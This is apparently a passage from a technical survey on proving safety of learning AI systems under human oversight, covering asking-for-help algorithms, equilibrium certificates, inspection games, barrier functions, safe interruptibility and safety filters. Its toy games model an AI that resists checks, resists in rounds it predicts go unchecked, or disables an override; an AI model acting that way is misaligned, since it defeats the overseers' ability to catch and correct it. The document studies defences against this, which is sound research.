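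Kosoy lets the agent *delegate* a decision to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in each state its probability of taking a long-run optimal action must exceed some ε. The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor, and one of them must be correct. There are also finitely many states and actions.

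The agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and follows a policy that is optimal under it for a while. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis it has not yet discarded gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the action can't lead to a trap, because the advisor never enters one. Otherwise the agent delegates to the advisor. Kosoy proves that the agent's regret relative to the optimal policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrinks at least as fast as (1 − γ)^(1/4) as the discount factor γ approaches 1 and the agent plans further ahead. With probability approaching 1, the number of delegations grows only like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Because regret is measured against the optimal policy, the agent can outperform its advisor.

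However, the regret bound includes a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, the bound falls below 1 only when 1 − γ is less than about 10⁻¹², which corresponds to planning over about a trillion steps.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops the list of hypotheses. In its model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe then, so the overall chance of avoiding it is the product of the payoffs. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's. Total regret has to go to zero, whereas an ordinary no-regret learner needs only its average regret per round to do so. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from what the mentor does when asked.

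The first result is an impossibility result. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question falls toward zero, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1, even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe. For example, if the possible situations are divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own right answer, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Even if each error carries only a 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe on average, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000.

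The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting. Plaut and colleagues also assume *local generalization*, which means that applying what the mentor did in one situation to another adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two. Their algorithm runs exponential weights over the possible policies. It asks the mentor at random times and uses the answers to update the weights, which keeps errors rare. It also asks whenever the mentor has not yet shown the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation, which limits the harm from each error. If n numbers describe a situation, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

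An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve nothing else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) therefore adds rewards and lets actions change later states permanently. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Many regret definitions instead evaluate the agent only in the states it reaches, so an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as a success if every action there is equally bad. Play/trust has zero regret for much the same reason.

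Under similar assumptions, the regret and the number of questions now both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Both therefore approach zero as a share of all steps, but very slowly unless n is small. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Share of steps with a question, after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
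| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is, which is an unsolved problem. They also suggest that starting from existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

All three results assume that the human answers whenever asked, so they leave out the "trusts" column of the ask/oversee table. They also assume that the human's policy is fixed, so a mentor who has answered 30,000 questions must be as careful as on the first day and must stay in practice when questions become rare. Kosoy's advisor must never enter a trap. The mentor in the other two papers may make mistakes, but the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, an agent with zero regret still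 has a 63% chance of causing one within 100,000 rounds. Finally, the algorithm specifies when the agent asks. If a system instead learned from rewards when to ask, we would need a separate argument that it keeps asking.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has no mentor and can either follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0 but teaches the agent nothing, while following the policy earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. The policy works in one familiar situation, and its reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less similar to that one. They prove that an agent that always acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation, can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee low regret. But when situations come independently from a fixed distribution, an agent's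 average regret shrinks to zero if it acts only within a trusted region and stops wherever the evidence shows that acting is harmful.

This method needs no human involvement during learning, but it requires that abstaining always be safe. An assistant can usually wait before sending a payment, but a self-driving car at motorway speed has no comparably safe way to do nothing.

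## Proving safety for every equilibrium

In the ask/oversee example, two players with no regret can stay at play/trust forever, so a regret bound alone doesn't guarantee that the game is safe. The bound would be enough if every long-run pattern of play that leaves both players without regret were safe. A designer who can prove this doesn't have to show that learning converges or find out which equilibrium it reaches.

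### Why the largest set matters

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Safety is harder to prove for a larger set, but the proof covers more learners. If all Nash equilibria are safe, the result applies only to players who reach one. If all correlated equilibria are safe, it applies to the average play of any learners whose swap regret vanishes. If all coarse correlated equilibria are safe, vanishing external regret is enough.

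Suppose unsafe outcomes have a probability of at most M in every coarse correlated equilibrium. The average play of learners with vanishing external regret approaches the set of these equilibria, so in the long run their share of unsafe rounds can't exceed M by any fixed amount. This holds even if the players cycle forever and each uses a different learning rule. If M is zero, the share of unsafe rounds shrinks to zero, but their number may still grow without limit.

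Checking only a smaller set of equilibria, such as the pure ones, can miss higher costs. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) describes a game in which four players each choose one of six resources, and each player's cost is the number of players using their resource, including themselves. In every pure equilibrium, each player has a resource to themselves and a cost of 1. The game also has a mixed equilibrium in which everyone chooses uniformly at random and has an average cost of 1.5.

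### A linear program for the worst case

The designer can calculate M with a *linear program*, which maximises a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. Let σ(s) be the probability of the joint action s, and let B be the set of unsafe joint actions. The program is

maximise Σ_{s in B} σ(s)

subject to Σₛ σ(s) [uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)] ≤ 0 for every player i and every action a,

where the probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1. The bracket is what player i would have gained in s by taking action a while the others did the same as before. Each constraint therefore requires that a fixed action would not have done better on average.

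Nadav and Roughgarden, in *The Limits of Smoothness*, use this program with the players' total cost as the objective. They also describe a *dual certificate*, which proves that a bound is correct. Adapted to safety, the certificate consists of a number p and a non-negative price z for each player and action, such that for every joint action s

1_B(s) ≤ p + Σᵢ Σₐ zᵢₐ [uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)].

The left side is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each bracket is at most zero on average, so the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most p. M is the smallest p that has a certificate. An auditor can check a certificate one cell at a time without solving the program.

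A certificate also bounds the share of unsafe rounds before regret has vanished. If each player i's external regret is at most rᵢ per round, that share is at most p plus, for each player, rᵢ times the sum of that player's multipliers.

In the inspection example, let the unsafe outcome be unchecked resistance. The constraints leave only one possible distribution, the mixed equilibrium, so M is 4/45. A certificate with prices of 1/40 for the AI's option of always resisting, 41/360 for the human's option of always checking and 1/90 for the human's option of never checking gives

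share of rounds with unchecked resistance ≤ 4/45 + r_AI/40 + r_H/8.

If both players use exponential weights for 10,000 rounds, this limit is about 9.6%, even though their play spirals outwards. The earlier limit of 11.7% used only the human's regret.

For the original ask/oversee game, the program returns 100%. Using a smaller set would not change this result, because play/trust is a Nash equilibrium and so belongs to all three sets.

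### When only the coarse set is unsafe

In another invented game, the AI can defer through channel 1, defer through channel 2, or resist, and the human can watch one channel. The AI's payoff comes first:

| | Human watches 1 | Human watches 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI defers through 1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **AI defers through 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **AI resists** | 0.9, 1 | −0.1, 0 |

Whatever the human does, the AI earns 0.1 more by deferring through channel 1 than by resisting. An AI assigned "resist" would therefore always gain by switching, so it never resists in a correlated equilibrium.

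Suppose that in 100 of 110 rounds the AI resists while the human watches channel 1, and in the other 10 it defers through channel 2 while the human watches channel 2. The AI earns 90 + 10 = 100. Always deferring through channel 1 would also have earned 100, with 10 more in the first group of rounds and 10 less in the second. Always deferring through channel 2 would have earned only 10, and always resisting 89. The human earns the maximum of 1 in every round. Neither player has any external regret, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which the AI resists with probability 10/11, or about 91%.

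No coarse correlated equilibrium of the game is worse. The certificate has p = 10/11 and a single weight, also 10/11, on the AI's option of always deferring through channel 1.

Low swap regret rules this pattern out because swap regret compares the AI's play with alternatives that replace only its resistance. Deferring through channel 1 in those 100 rounds would have gained the AI 10, so its swap regret is 1/11 per round. In general, an AI with swap regret of at most r per round resists in at most a fraction 10r of the rounds. For this bound to keep resistance below 1% of rounds, a developer would need swap regret below 0.001 per round.

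Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, give a more extreme example. Two players want to coordinate on one of two actions, and each action has a slightly worse duplicate. If they coordinate on one duplicate half the time and on the other duplicate the rest of the time, neither has external regret, although every action they take is strictly dominated. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk conclude that convergence to the coarse set often reveals very little about what players will do.

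### The cost of checking every equilibrium

If the designer has the full payoff table, the largest set, that of coarse correlated equilibria, is also one of the easiest to check. For an AI with m actions and a human with n, the linear program has mn unknown probabilities and only m + n incentive constraints. The program for correlated equilibria has m(m − 1) + n(n − 1) constraints, which is still manageable.

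Nash equilibria are much harder to check because the players randomise independently, so the constraints are no longer weighted sums. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, prove that deciding whether a game has a Nash equilibrium with certain natural properties is NP-hard, even for symmetric two-player games. *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (2020) covers a question closer to safety, which is whether some Nash equilibrium uses given actions, such as resisting. With three or more players, this question is *∃R-complete*, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

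*On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) compares the sets on the related question of whether some equilibrium gives the players a total payoff above a threshold. The table combines the paper's results with the linear program for coarse equilibria. The last column covers games in which players move in sequence, random events can occur, and the number of players is not fixed.

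| Set | Payoff table, two players | Payoff table, three or more players | Game tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | NP-complete | ∃R-complete | ∃R-complete |
| Correlated | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | PSPACE-hard |
| Coarse correlated | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |

The order partly reverses in game trees. The game-tree entry for correlated equilibria applies when each player receives a whole plan before the game begins. Cheval and colleagues show that an optimal set of plans can be exponentially large.

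*Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (2020) gives an efficient method for game trees with two players who both observe every random event. The method does not cover the File Deletion Game, because each player has private information.

Games with many agents are difficult even without states. Twenty agents with three actions each have about 3.5 billion joint actions. Many such games can be described more compactly, but *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* (2011) reports that finding the best correlated equilibrium is then often NP-hard. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (Barman and Ligett, 2015) shows that, in compactly described games, even finding a coarse correlated equilibrium with a total payoff better than the worst possible is NP-hard. So unless P =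 NP, no efficient learning rule can guarantee a result better than the worst in all such games.

In a game with states, the designer can apply the program to whole policies. With two actions in each of ten states, as in a typical tool-use scenario, each player has 1,024 deterministic policies, and the two players together have about a million combinations. A computer can still solve a program that large. The lava grid has 120 squares, so each player has about 10³⁶ policies, far too many for a computer to handle this way.

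A more compact approach considers only joint policies that depend on the current state, but finding even one such equilibrium can be hard. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that finding an approximate coarse equilibrium is PPAD-hard for two players if the equilibrium conditions must hold in every state. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem remains hard when each player has two actions and only one player influences which state comes next. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that in games without states, replacing Nash equilibria with coarse ones makes the computation easy.

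Farina and colleagues note that the problem becomes tractable again if the policy may also change over time, because one can then work backwards from the end. But all these results concern finding one equilibrium. That is easy when the AI and the human share rewards, because a planner who controls both players can compute their best joint policy. A proof of safety also has to rule out every unsafe equilibrium, including ones like play/trust.

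### Redesigning the ask/oversee example

Designers can avoid much of this computation by changing the game so that the unsafe action is a mistake whatever the other player does. Suppose that oversight in the ask/oversee example works even if the AI does not ask. Only one cell changes, from −10.1 to −0.1:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI plays** | −10 | −0.1 |
| **AI asks** | −10.1 | −0.2 |

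The human now loses 9.9 by trusting instead of overseeing, whether the AI plays or asks. If the human trusts in a share f of the rounds, always overseeing would have earned them exactly 9.9f more per round. So if their average external regret is at most r,

f ≤ r/9.9.

This holds on every learning path and after any number of rounds, even if the AI has high regret or doesn't learn at all. For a human who uses exponential weights, the limit is about 12 unsafe proposals in 10,000 rounds, the same as the earlier limit for a learning AI whose human always oversees. The unsafe basin has disappeared because play/trust is no longer an equilibrium.

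But the redesign depends on an override. Overman and Bayati left an override out of their model because they assumed it would be too burdensome or infeasible, and because they wanted to study the AI's incentive to defer separately from external enforcement. To provide one, a developer must either hold each action until the human has had a chance to stop it or be able to reverse it afterwards. The human must also oversee every step, safe or not.

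Under the new guarantee, safety comes from the human's ability to overrule the AI, not from the AI's deference. The AI learns to play instead of asking, because asking carries a penalty of 0.1 and no longer has any benefit. If the AI could disable the override, the game would revert to the original, which has an unsafe equilibrium.

An unreliable override can preserve the incentive to defer. Suppose overseeing an AI that has not asked stops only half of the unsafe proposals. Play/oversee then has a payoff of −5.1. The human still gains at least 4.9 by overseeing, whatever the AI does. When the human oversees, the AI gains 4.9 by asking, so ask/oversee is the only coarse correlated equilibrium. The same holds for any override that works more than 1% and less than 99% of the time. But near either end of that range, one player gains little from the safe action, so the limit on unsafe rounds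 is weak.

### Smoothness arguments

Roughgarden developed a general way to prove bounds for all coarse correlated equilibria at once. Let Cᵢ be player i's cost, C the total cost, and s* the best outcome. The game is *(λ, μ)-smooth*, with μ below 1, if for every outcome s

Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

The left side adds up the players' costs when each in turn switches to their part of the best outcome while the others stay where they are. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player can lower their average cost by always making this switch. The average total cost is therefore at most λC(s*) plus μ times itself, and so at most λ/(1 − μ) times the best possible cost. The same bound holds for the average cost of no-regret learners, apart from an error that shrinks to zero.

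For games where players share resources and each resource's cost rises linearly with the number of users, λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3 work, so the average total cost is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible. A bound on total cost also limits how often players take unsafe actions, if each one adds enough to the total. In ask/oversee, the lowest possible total cost is 0.4, and each unsafe action costs the two players 100 together. If a factor of 2.5 applied there, the average total cost would be at most 1, so at most 1% of steps could be unsafe.

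But no such factor applies to the original game. Play/trust has a total cost of 20, which is 50 times that of ask/oversee, so no smoothness argument can give a factor below 50. In the redesigned game, the best outcome is play/oversee, and λ = μ = 1/2 satisfies the smoothness condition in every cell. This gives a factor of 1, so every coarse correlated equilibrium is as good as the best outcome.

Smoothness fails when one player's part of the best outcome achieves little without the others' parts. In one of Roughgarden's examples, players build links in a network and suffer infinite cost if it is disconnected. If one player switches to their links from the best network while the others keep their existing ones, the result may be disconnected, so no finite λ and μ satisfy the smoothness condition. A milder form of this problem arises when the AI asks but the human trusts, because asking then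 achieves little.

A smoothness argument amounts to a dual certificate that gives every player the same weight. Nadav and Roughgarden show that allowing a separate weight for each player can give a better bound. In a game where two jobs share two machines, separate weights improve the bound from a factor of about 1.78 to 1.63.

### Implementation and payments

Economists have long studied how to design rules that leave no bad equilibrium. In a paper first circulated in 1977, Eric Maskin asked when a designer can make *every* Nash equilibrium produce a desired outcome, whatever the players' preferences. This is called *full implementation*. Maskin showed that it requires *monotonicity*, which means that a designer who wants an outcome must still want it after any change in preferences that doesn't lower it relative to the alternatives in anyone's ranking. His best-known sufficient conditions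 need at least three players, so they don't cover one human and one AI.

William Sandholm's work on *evolutionary implementation* in the 2000s addressed the problem of learning more directly. Its goal was for a broad range of learning processes to reach the desired outcome from any starting point. His main tool was to charge players for the costs they impose on others. Such charges would not help in ask/oversee, because each player already bears the full loss and still has no reason to leave play/trust unilaterally.

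Another option is to pay players for keeping to a target equilibrium when others deviate. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator who knows the game and an upper bound on the players' regret, but not their learning rules. The mediator chooses a pure Nash equilibrium as the target. With payoffs between 0 and 1, each player who takes their target action receives a small bonus α, plus 1 if another player deviates. The target action is then better by at least α whatever the others do, so a player with low regret can't deviate often.

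Ask/oversee is already a strict equilibrium, so it needs no bonus. Suppose the AI receives 10 when it asks and the human trusts, and the human receives 10 when they oversee and the AI plays. Each player then gains 9.9 by taking the safe action, whatever the other does. If both use exponential weights for 10,000 rounds, each takes the unsafe action in at most 59 rounds on average. At most about 24 unsafe proposals therefore go through, and neither player receives more than about 590 in total payments. The payments stop once the players settle at ask/oversee, because neither payment is made there.

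The human has the same payoffs as in the redesigned game, although nobody has built an override. The payment compensates the human for overseeing an AI that has not yet learned to ask, but it does not prevent the harm in those rounds. The AI's payments are numbers in its training reward, but the human would have to be paid in something they value.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough for every game and all no-regret learners. In their counterexample, the players stay at the bad equilibrium as long as it remains an equilibrium under the mediator's payments. When it doesn't, they switch to an outcome that brings them a large payment. The mediator can afford only a limited number of these payments, and the players' regret stays within the allowed limit.

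Steering works in games without states if the total budget can grow with the number of rounds, even if it grows more slowly. Over T rounds, both the average payment and the distance from the target shrink like T^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. In sequential games where the mediator sees only what the players did, and not what they would have done in situations that never arose, no constant limit on the payment per round is enough for every game. If that limit can grow with the number of rounds, steering works, but halving the average payment and the distance takes 256 times as many rounds. This case is more relevant to tool use, where an overseer also sees only what the AI did.

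### Is the requirement too strong?

A test that covers every coarse correlated equilibrium rejects some games that would be safe in practice. The original ask/oversee game fails, although almost all random starting points lead to the safe equilibrium. The two-channel game fails because of a pattern of play that standard learners would not sustain. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that a large class of no-regret rules eliminates strictly dominated actions, and their argument also covers exponential weights. If both players used such rules, a designer could delete the dominated actions before running the linear program. In the two-channel game, this would leave no resistance.

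The designer has to know the players' learning rules, which is difficult because nobody chooses the human's. Ordinary learners can also produce joint play that is not a correlated equilibrium. In Deng and colleagues' auditing example, the AI has no external regret over the whole history and the human has almost none, so their joint play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. But it is far from a correlated equilibrium because the human's swap regret is high. A designer who checked only the correlated equilibria would have missed this outcome.

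Assuming low regret is easier to defend when the proof needs it from only one player. A bound that needs low regret from both players does not cover an AI trained by policy gradient, because the AI's regret may stay high. In the redesigned ask/oversee game, the AI's learning rule doesn't matter, so the designer only needs evidence about the human's regret.

A failed test is still useful because the linear program's solution is a specific pattern of unsafe play. If the pattern puts weight on a dominated action, as in the game with two channels, evidence that the AI drops such actions would be enough to rule it out. If the pattern is a strict equilibrium, such as play/trust, no assumption about regret will exclude it, so the designer has to change the payoffs or control where learning starts.

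## Keeping the whole learning path inside a safe set

A developer who controls where learning starts may be able to prove that behaviour never leaves a safe set. This guarantee covers every step of learning, including the transient, whether the players converge or keep cycling within the set.

### Testing the boundary

A set of behaviours is *invariant* if learning that starts inside it never leaves. Proving this doesn't require following any path to its end, because a path can leave only through the boundary. Let x be the players' current behaviour and dx/dt = f(x) the learning rule. Describe the set as all x with h(x) ≥ 0, where h is a smooth function whose gradient is not zero on the boundary. A theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942 implies that, if each starting point leads to a single path, the set is invariant exactly when

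∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0.

The left side is the rate at which h changes, so h must not be falling anywhere on the boundary.

In the ask/oversee example, we can take the region where the AI asks and the human oversees, each with probability at least m, for some m above 1%. On the edge where the AI asks with probability m, the human still oversees with probability at least m, so the AI gains at least 10m − 0.1 by asking. This gain is positive because m is above 1%, so the AI asks more often. The same argument works on the edge where the human oversees with probability m.

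This argument uses only the sign of each gain, so the region where both rates exceed 1% is invariant under replicator dynamics, policy gradient and every other rule that shifts probability towards the currently better action, however fast each player learns. But the border between the two basins moves when one player learns faster. The 1% region is also the largest one that leads to ask/oversee at all learning speeds, because if one player starts below 1%, the other may adjust so quickly that both end up below it.

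An invariant region can still be unsafe. The share of steps with an unsafe action is 0.2(1 − pq), where p is the probability of asking and q the probability of overseeing. With a floor of 2% on both probabilities, this share can be as high as 19.99%, barely below the 20% without oversight. A floor of 90% limits it to 3.8%, and a floor of 99% to 0.4%. These lower limits hold only if both players start above the corresponding floor.

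The players must also know which action is currently better. Suppose the human oversees 2% of the time and the AI estimates the value of asking from 32 attempts. There is a 52% chance that the human oversaw none of them, so that asking appears to achieve nothing. At 20% oversight, that chance falls to 0.08%. A floor therefore needs a margin above 1%. A learner that responds to the average of a long history can also fall below the floor, because playing may still have the better average after the human has started to oversee.

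### Committing to check

In the inspection example, the loops of the replicator dynamics enclose invariant regions, but a region that includes a 56% rate of resistance is of little use. The human can create a better one by committing, as described earlier, to check a random 25% or more of rounds. Resisting then always has a lower payoff than deferring, so resistance can only become rarer. The set of states in which the AI resists no more often than it does now is therefore invariant, whatever the current rate.

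Suppose the AI starts by resisting half of the time and learns by exponential weights with a step size of 0.01. Over 10,000 rounds under the commitment, the human loses 2,500 from checks and another 1,870 because the AI resists unchecked about 208 times before it stops. Checking 30% of rounds adds 500 to the loss from checks but cuts unchecked resistance to about 97 rounds, so the total loss falls from about 4,370 to 3,870. In the mixed equilibrium, the human would lose 10,000.

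Several changes can break the guarantee:

- The human stops checking, which becomes tempting once the AI defers.
- The checks miss too much. If a check catches resistance with probability d, the effective rate is 0.25d, which exceeds 20% only if d is above 80%.
- Resistance becomes more tempting. If the gain from unchecked resistance rises from 1 to more than 4/3, a 25% rate of checks no longer deters it.
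- The AI can predict which rounds the human will check, and resists in the others.

### States that are already lost

Suppose the human has to train new staff before increasing checks, so they can raise the checking rate by only 5 percentage points per 100 rounds, while the AI learns as before. The human wants to keep resistance from exceeding 10%. If they aren't checking at all, they need 400 rounds to reach a 20% checking rate, and in that time the odds of resistance multiply by e², or about 7.4. They must start raising the rate before resistance passes 1.5%. If they already check 10% of rounds, they can wait until resistance reaches 6.3%.

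Jean-Pierre Aubin, a mathematician, built a theory around this distinction between states that are acceptable now and states from which someone can keep things acceptable. If K is the set of acceptable states, its *viability kernel* is

Viab(K) = {x₀ in K : some control keeps x(t) in K for all t ≥ 0}.

A state with 3% resistance and no checks satisfies the 10% limit but lies outside the viability kernel, because resistance climbs to about 19% even if the human raises checks as fast as possible. Another way to prove safety is to show that the *reachable set*, which is every state the system can get to from given starting points, contains no failure.

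A *barrier function* proves that a region is viable without simulating the future. It is a function h that is negative in every unacceptable state and for which, wherever h ≥ 0, some allowed control achieves

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for a fixed α ≥ 0. The function may fall inside the region, but its fall must slow to nothing at the edge. In the staffing example, with r the rate of resistance and c the rate of checks, one barrier function is

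h(r, c) = ln(1/9) − ln(r/(1 − r)) − 2(1 − 5c)²,

without the last term once c reaches 1/5. While the human raises checks at full speed, the last two terms change by equal and opposite amounts, so h stays constant until c reaches 1/5 and never falls afterwards.

For systems without such a convenient formula, engineers use *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, which works backwards from failure:

1. Choose a margin ℓ(x) that is negative exactly in the failure states. In the staffing example, this is ln(1/9) − ln(r/(1 − r)).
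2. Divide the possible states into a grid and set V₀(x) = ℓ(x).
3. At every grid point, compute Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ℓ(x), maxₐ min_b Vₖ(f(x, a, b))}. Here a is the controller's action, b is anything the controller cannot choose, and f gives the next state.
4. Repeat until V stops changing. The states with V ≥ 0 are those that the controller can keep safe against every b, and the maximising a is the action that does so.

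In continuous time, step 3 becomes a partial differential equation, solved backwards from V = ℓ at the end:

min{ℓ − V, ∂V/∂t + maxₐ min_b ∇V · f} = 0.

With 3% resistance and no checks, the margin is 1.28. With a horizon of 100 rounds, V falls to 0.40, which still counts as safe. At 200 rounds V is −0.22, and at 400 it settles at −0.72. An auditor who looked only 100 rounds ahead would approve a state that the human can no longer keep safe.

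### Theorem 4 of the Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati prove a guarantee about a path in which the human's value plays the part of h. Their Theorem 4 starts from any policy for the AI and changes it one state at a time, always from asking to playing. The game must be a Markov potential game and satisfy the ask-burden assumption. If no change lowers the AI's value from a fixed start state s₀, then no change lowers the human's value from s₀ either:

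V_AI(πᵏ⁺¹, π_H) ≥ V_AI(πᵏ, π_H) for all k implies V_H(πᵏ⁺¹, π_H) ≥ V_H(πᵏ, π_H) for all k.

The proof applies Theorem 1 to each change in turn. Theorem 1 measures value from the state where the AI's choice changes. Nothing differs until play first reaches that state, so a change that affects the value at s₀ moves both values in the same direction.

Theorem 4's main limit, like Theorem 1's, is that it assumes π_H stays fixed. If a tired human at ask/oversee starts to trust and the AI then switches to playing, the theorem covers only the AI's switch, which gains 0.1, although the human loses 9.8 over the whole path. The theorem also doesn't cover changes from playing to asking, and it protects the human's value relative to the starting policy, which may already be unsafe.

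When each player's reward is a shared term plus a private term of size at most κ, the two players' values always lie within 2κ/(1 − γ) of each other. So if the AI's value never falls, the human's value can end at most 4κ/(1 − γ) below where it began, regardless of the number of changes.

When the players share exactly the same rewards, a stronger result holds, even if the human is also learning. Under replicator dynamics, the potential Φ of the ask/oversee game never falls, so play that starts with Φ at or above a given level stays at or above it. For example, if the players start with an expected payoff of at least −5, fewer than 10% of steps are unsafe at any point during learning. The result requires both players to learn from exact payoffs in small enough steps, and it does not cover a human whose behaviour changes because of fatigue rather than learning.

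### Interruptions that do not distort learning

Human interventions can change what AI systems learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is too close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely, and when it snows, Adam is afraid to brake even though he still can.

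Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong defined *safe interruptibility* for a single learner in 2016. Roughly, the learner should end up with a policy that would be optimal if nobody interrupted it again. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't carry over to several learners, because an agent's optimal policy depends on the others and learning generally isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. They therefore place the requirement on each step of learning. An agent keeps a table of *Q-values*, its estimates of the long-run reward from each action. Given the agents' current Q-values, the state and the actions taken, the distribution of the next Q-values must not depend on θ, the probability that an agent obeys an interruption. The agents must also keep trying every combination of actions in every state.

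Q-learning, a standard method, passes this test if each agent sees what all the others did. It can fail if agents see only their own actions, because they then learn from the others' interrupted behaviour as if it were normal. To fix this, El Mhamdi and colleagues mark interrupted steps and remove them from the training data.

This keeps each update free of distortion but doesn't keep behaviour inside a safe region. Interruptions can still make agents visit some states more often, and this may affect which equilibrium they reach. Removing the marked steps can even discourage deference. Suppose the overseer in ask/oversee is also a learning system, and its operator forces it to oversee 10% of the time. An AI that learns from those steps learns that asking is the better choice. If the developer removes them, the AI learns only from what the overseer does when it isn't forced, and it may then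 choose to trust.

The exploration requirement also reduces safety, because agents must sometimes ignore interruptions. In one of El Mhamdi and colleagues' examples, an agent obeys an interruption with probability θ = 1 − c/log t after t steps. With c = 1, it would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed these slow rates for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and they expect that practical systems could use faster ones.

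### Safety filters

Control engineers often leave the learning algorithm unchanged and restrict which of its actions take effect. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac and Akametalu, 2017) describes a method that uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and works with any learning algorithm. The method overrides the learner only when the computed safety guarantee requires it or when new observations reduce confidence in that guarantee. In a test, a quadrotor learned to fly by policy gradient without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a simple point mass. It also retreated safely from a strong disturbance introduced during flight.

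Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, extend this idea to AI systems that interact with people. Their example is a chatbot helping a child to prepare food. Telling the child to fetch a bowl is harmless in itself, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave, so the chatbot should ask for a microwave-safe one at the start. Their *safety filter* has three parts:

- A fallback policy tries only to avoid failure.
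- A monitor checks whether the fallback could still succeed after the AI's proposed action.
- An intervention rule replaces any proposal that fails this check.

The theorem guarantees that if the monitor is accurate and the starting state passes its check, the AI's internal state never enters the failure set, whatever the AI's ordinary policy proposes. This holds however the human behaves, including learning, cycling or acting irrationally, as long as each action stays within a bound that the designer sets. However, the failure set contains the situations that the AI would assess as possible failures, so the theorem does not cover harm that the AI fails to recognise.

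In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained an approximate version of this proposed framework, using a one-billion-parameter language model as the filter. In a simulated driving task, the fallback policy on its own reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version given the obstacles' true positions succeeded in 85.2%. The filter flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery then failed, so it often overestimated its ability to recover.

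Another test used a filter that could only advise a driver, played by another language model. With an ordinary driver, the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who listened only to advice that seemed urgent, it fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The filter intervened in 62% of steps with the first driver and 72% with the second. It was given the correct steering action, so it only had to phrase the advice persuasively. The improvements are useful but fall well short of the theorem's guarantee that failure never happens.

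*BarrierSteer* (2026) uses classifiers of a language model's hidden states, the internal values from which the model computes its next word, as barrier functions. It shifts those states towards the region that the classifiers mark as safe. In one test, replacing neural network classifiers with linear ones more than tripled the rate of harmful output. The protection from a learned barrier therefore depends on how closely its boundary matches the real boundary between safe and unsafe states.

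### Why the computation is difficult

A Hamilton–Jacobi computation becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 100 values per variable, a grid over the two ask/oversee probabilities has 10,000 points. In a tool-use scenario with ten states, each player has ten probabilities, so the grid has 10⁴⁰ points.

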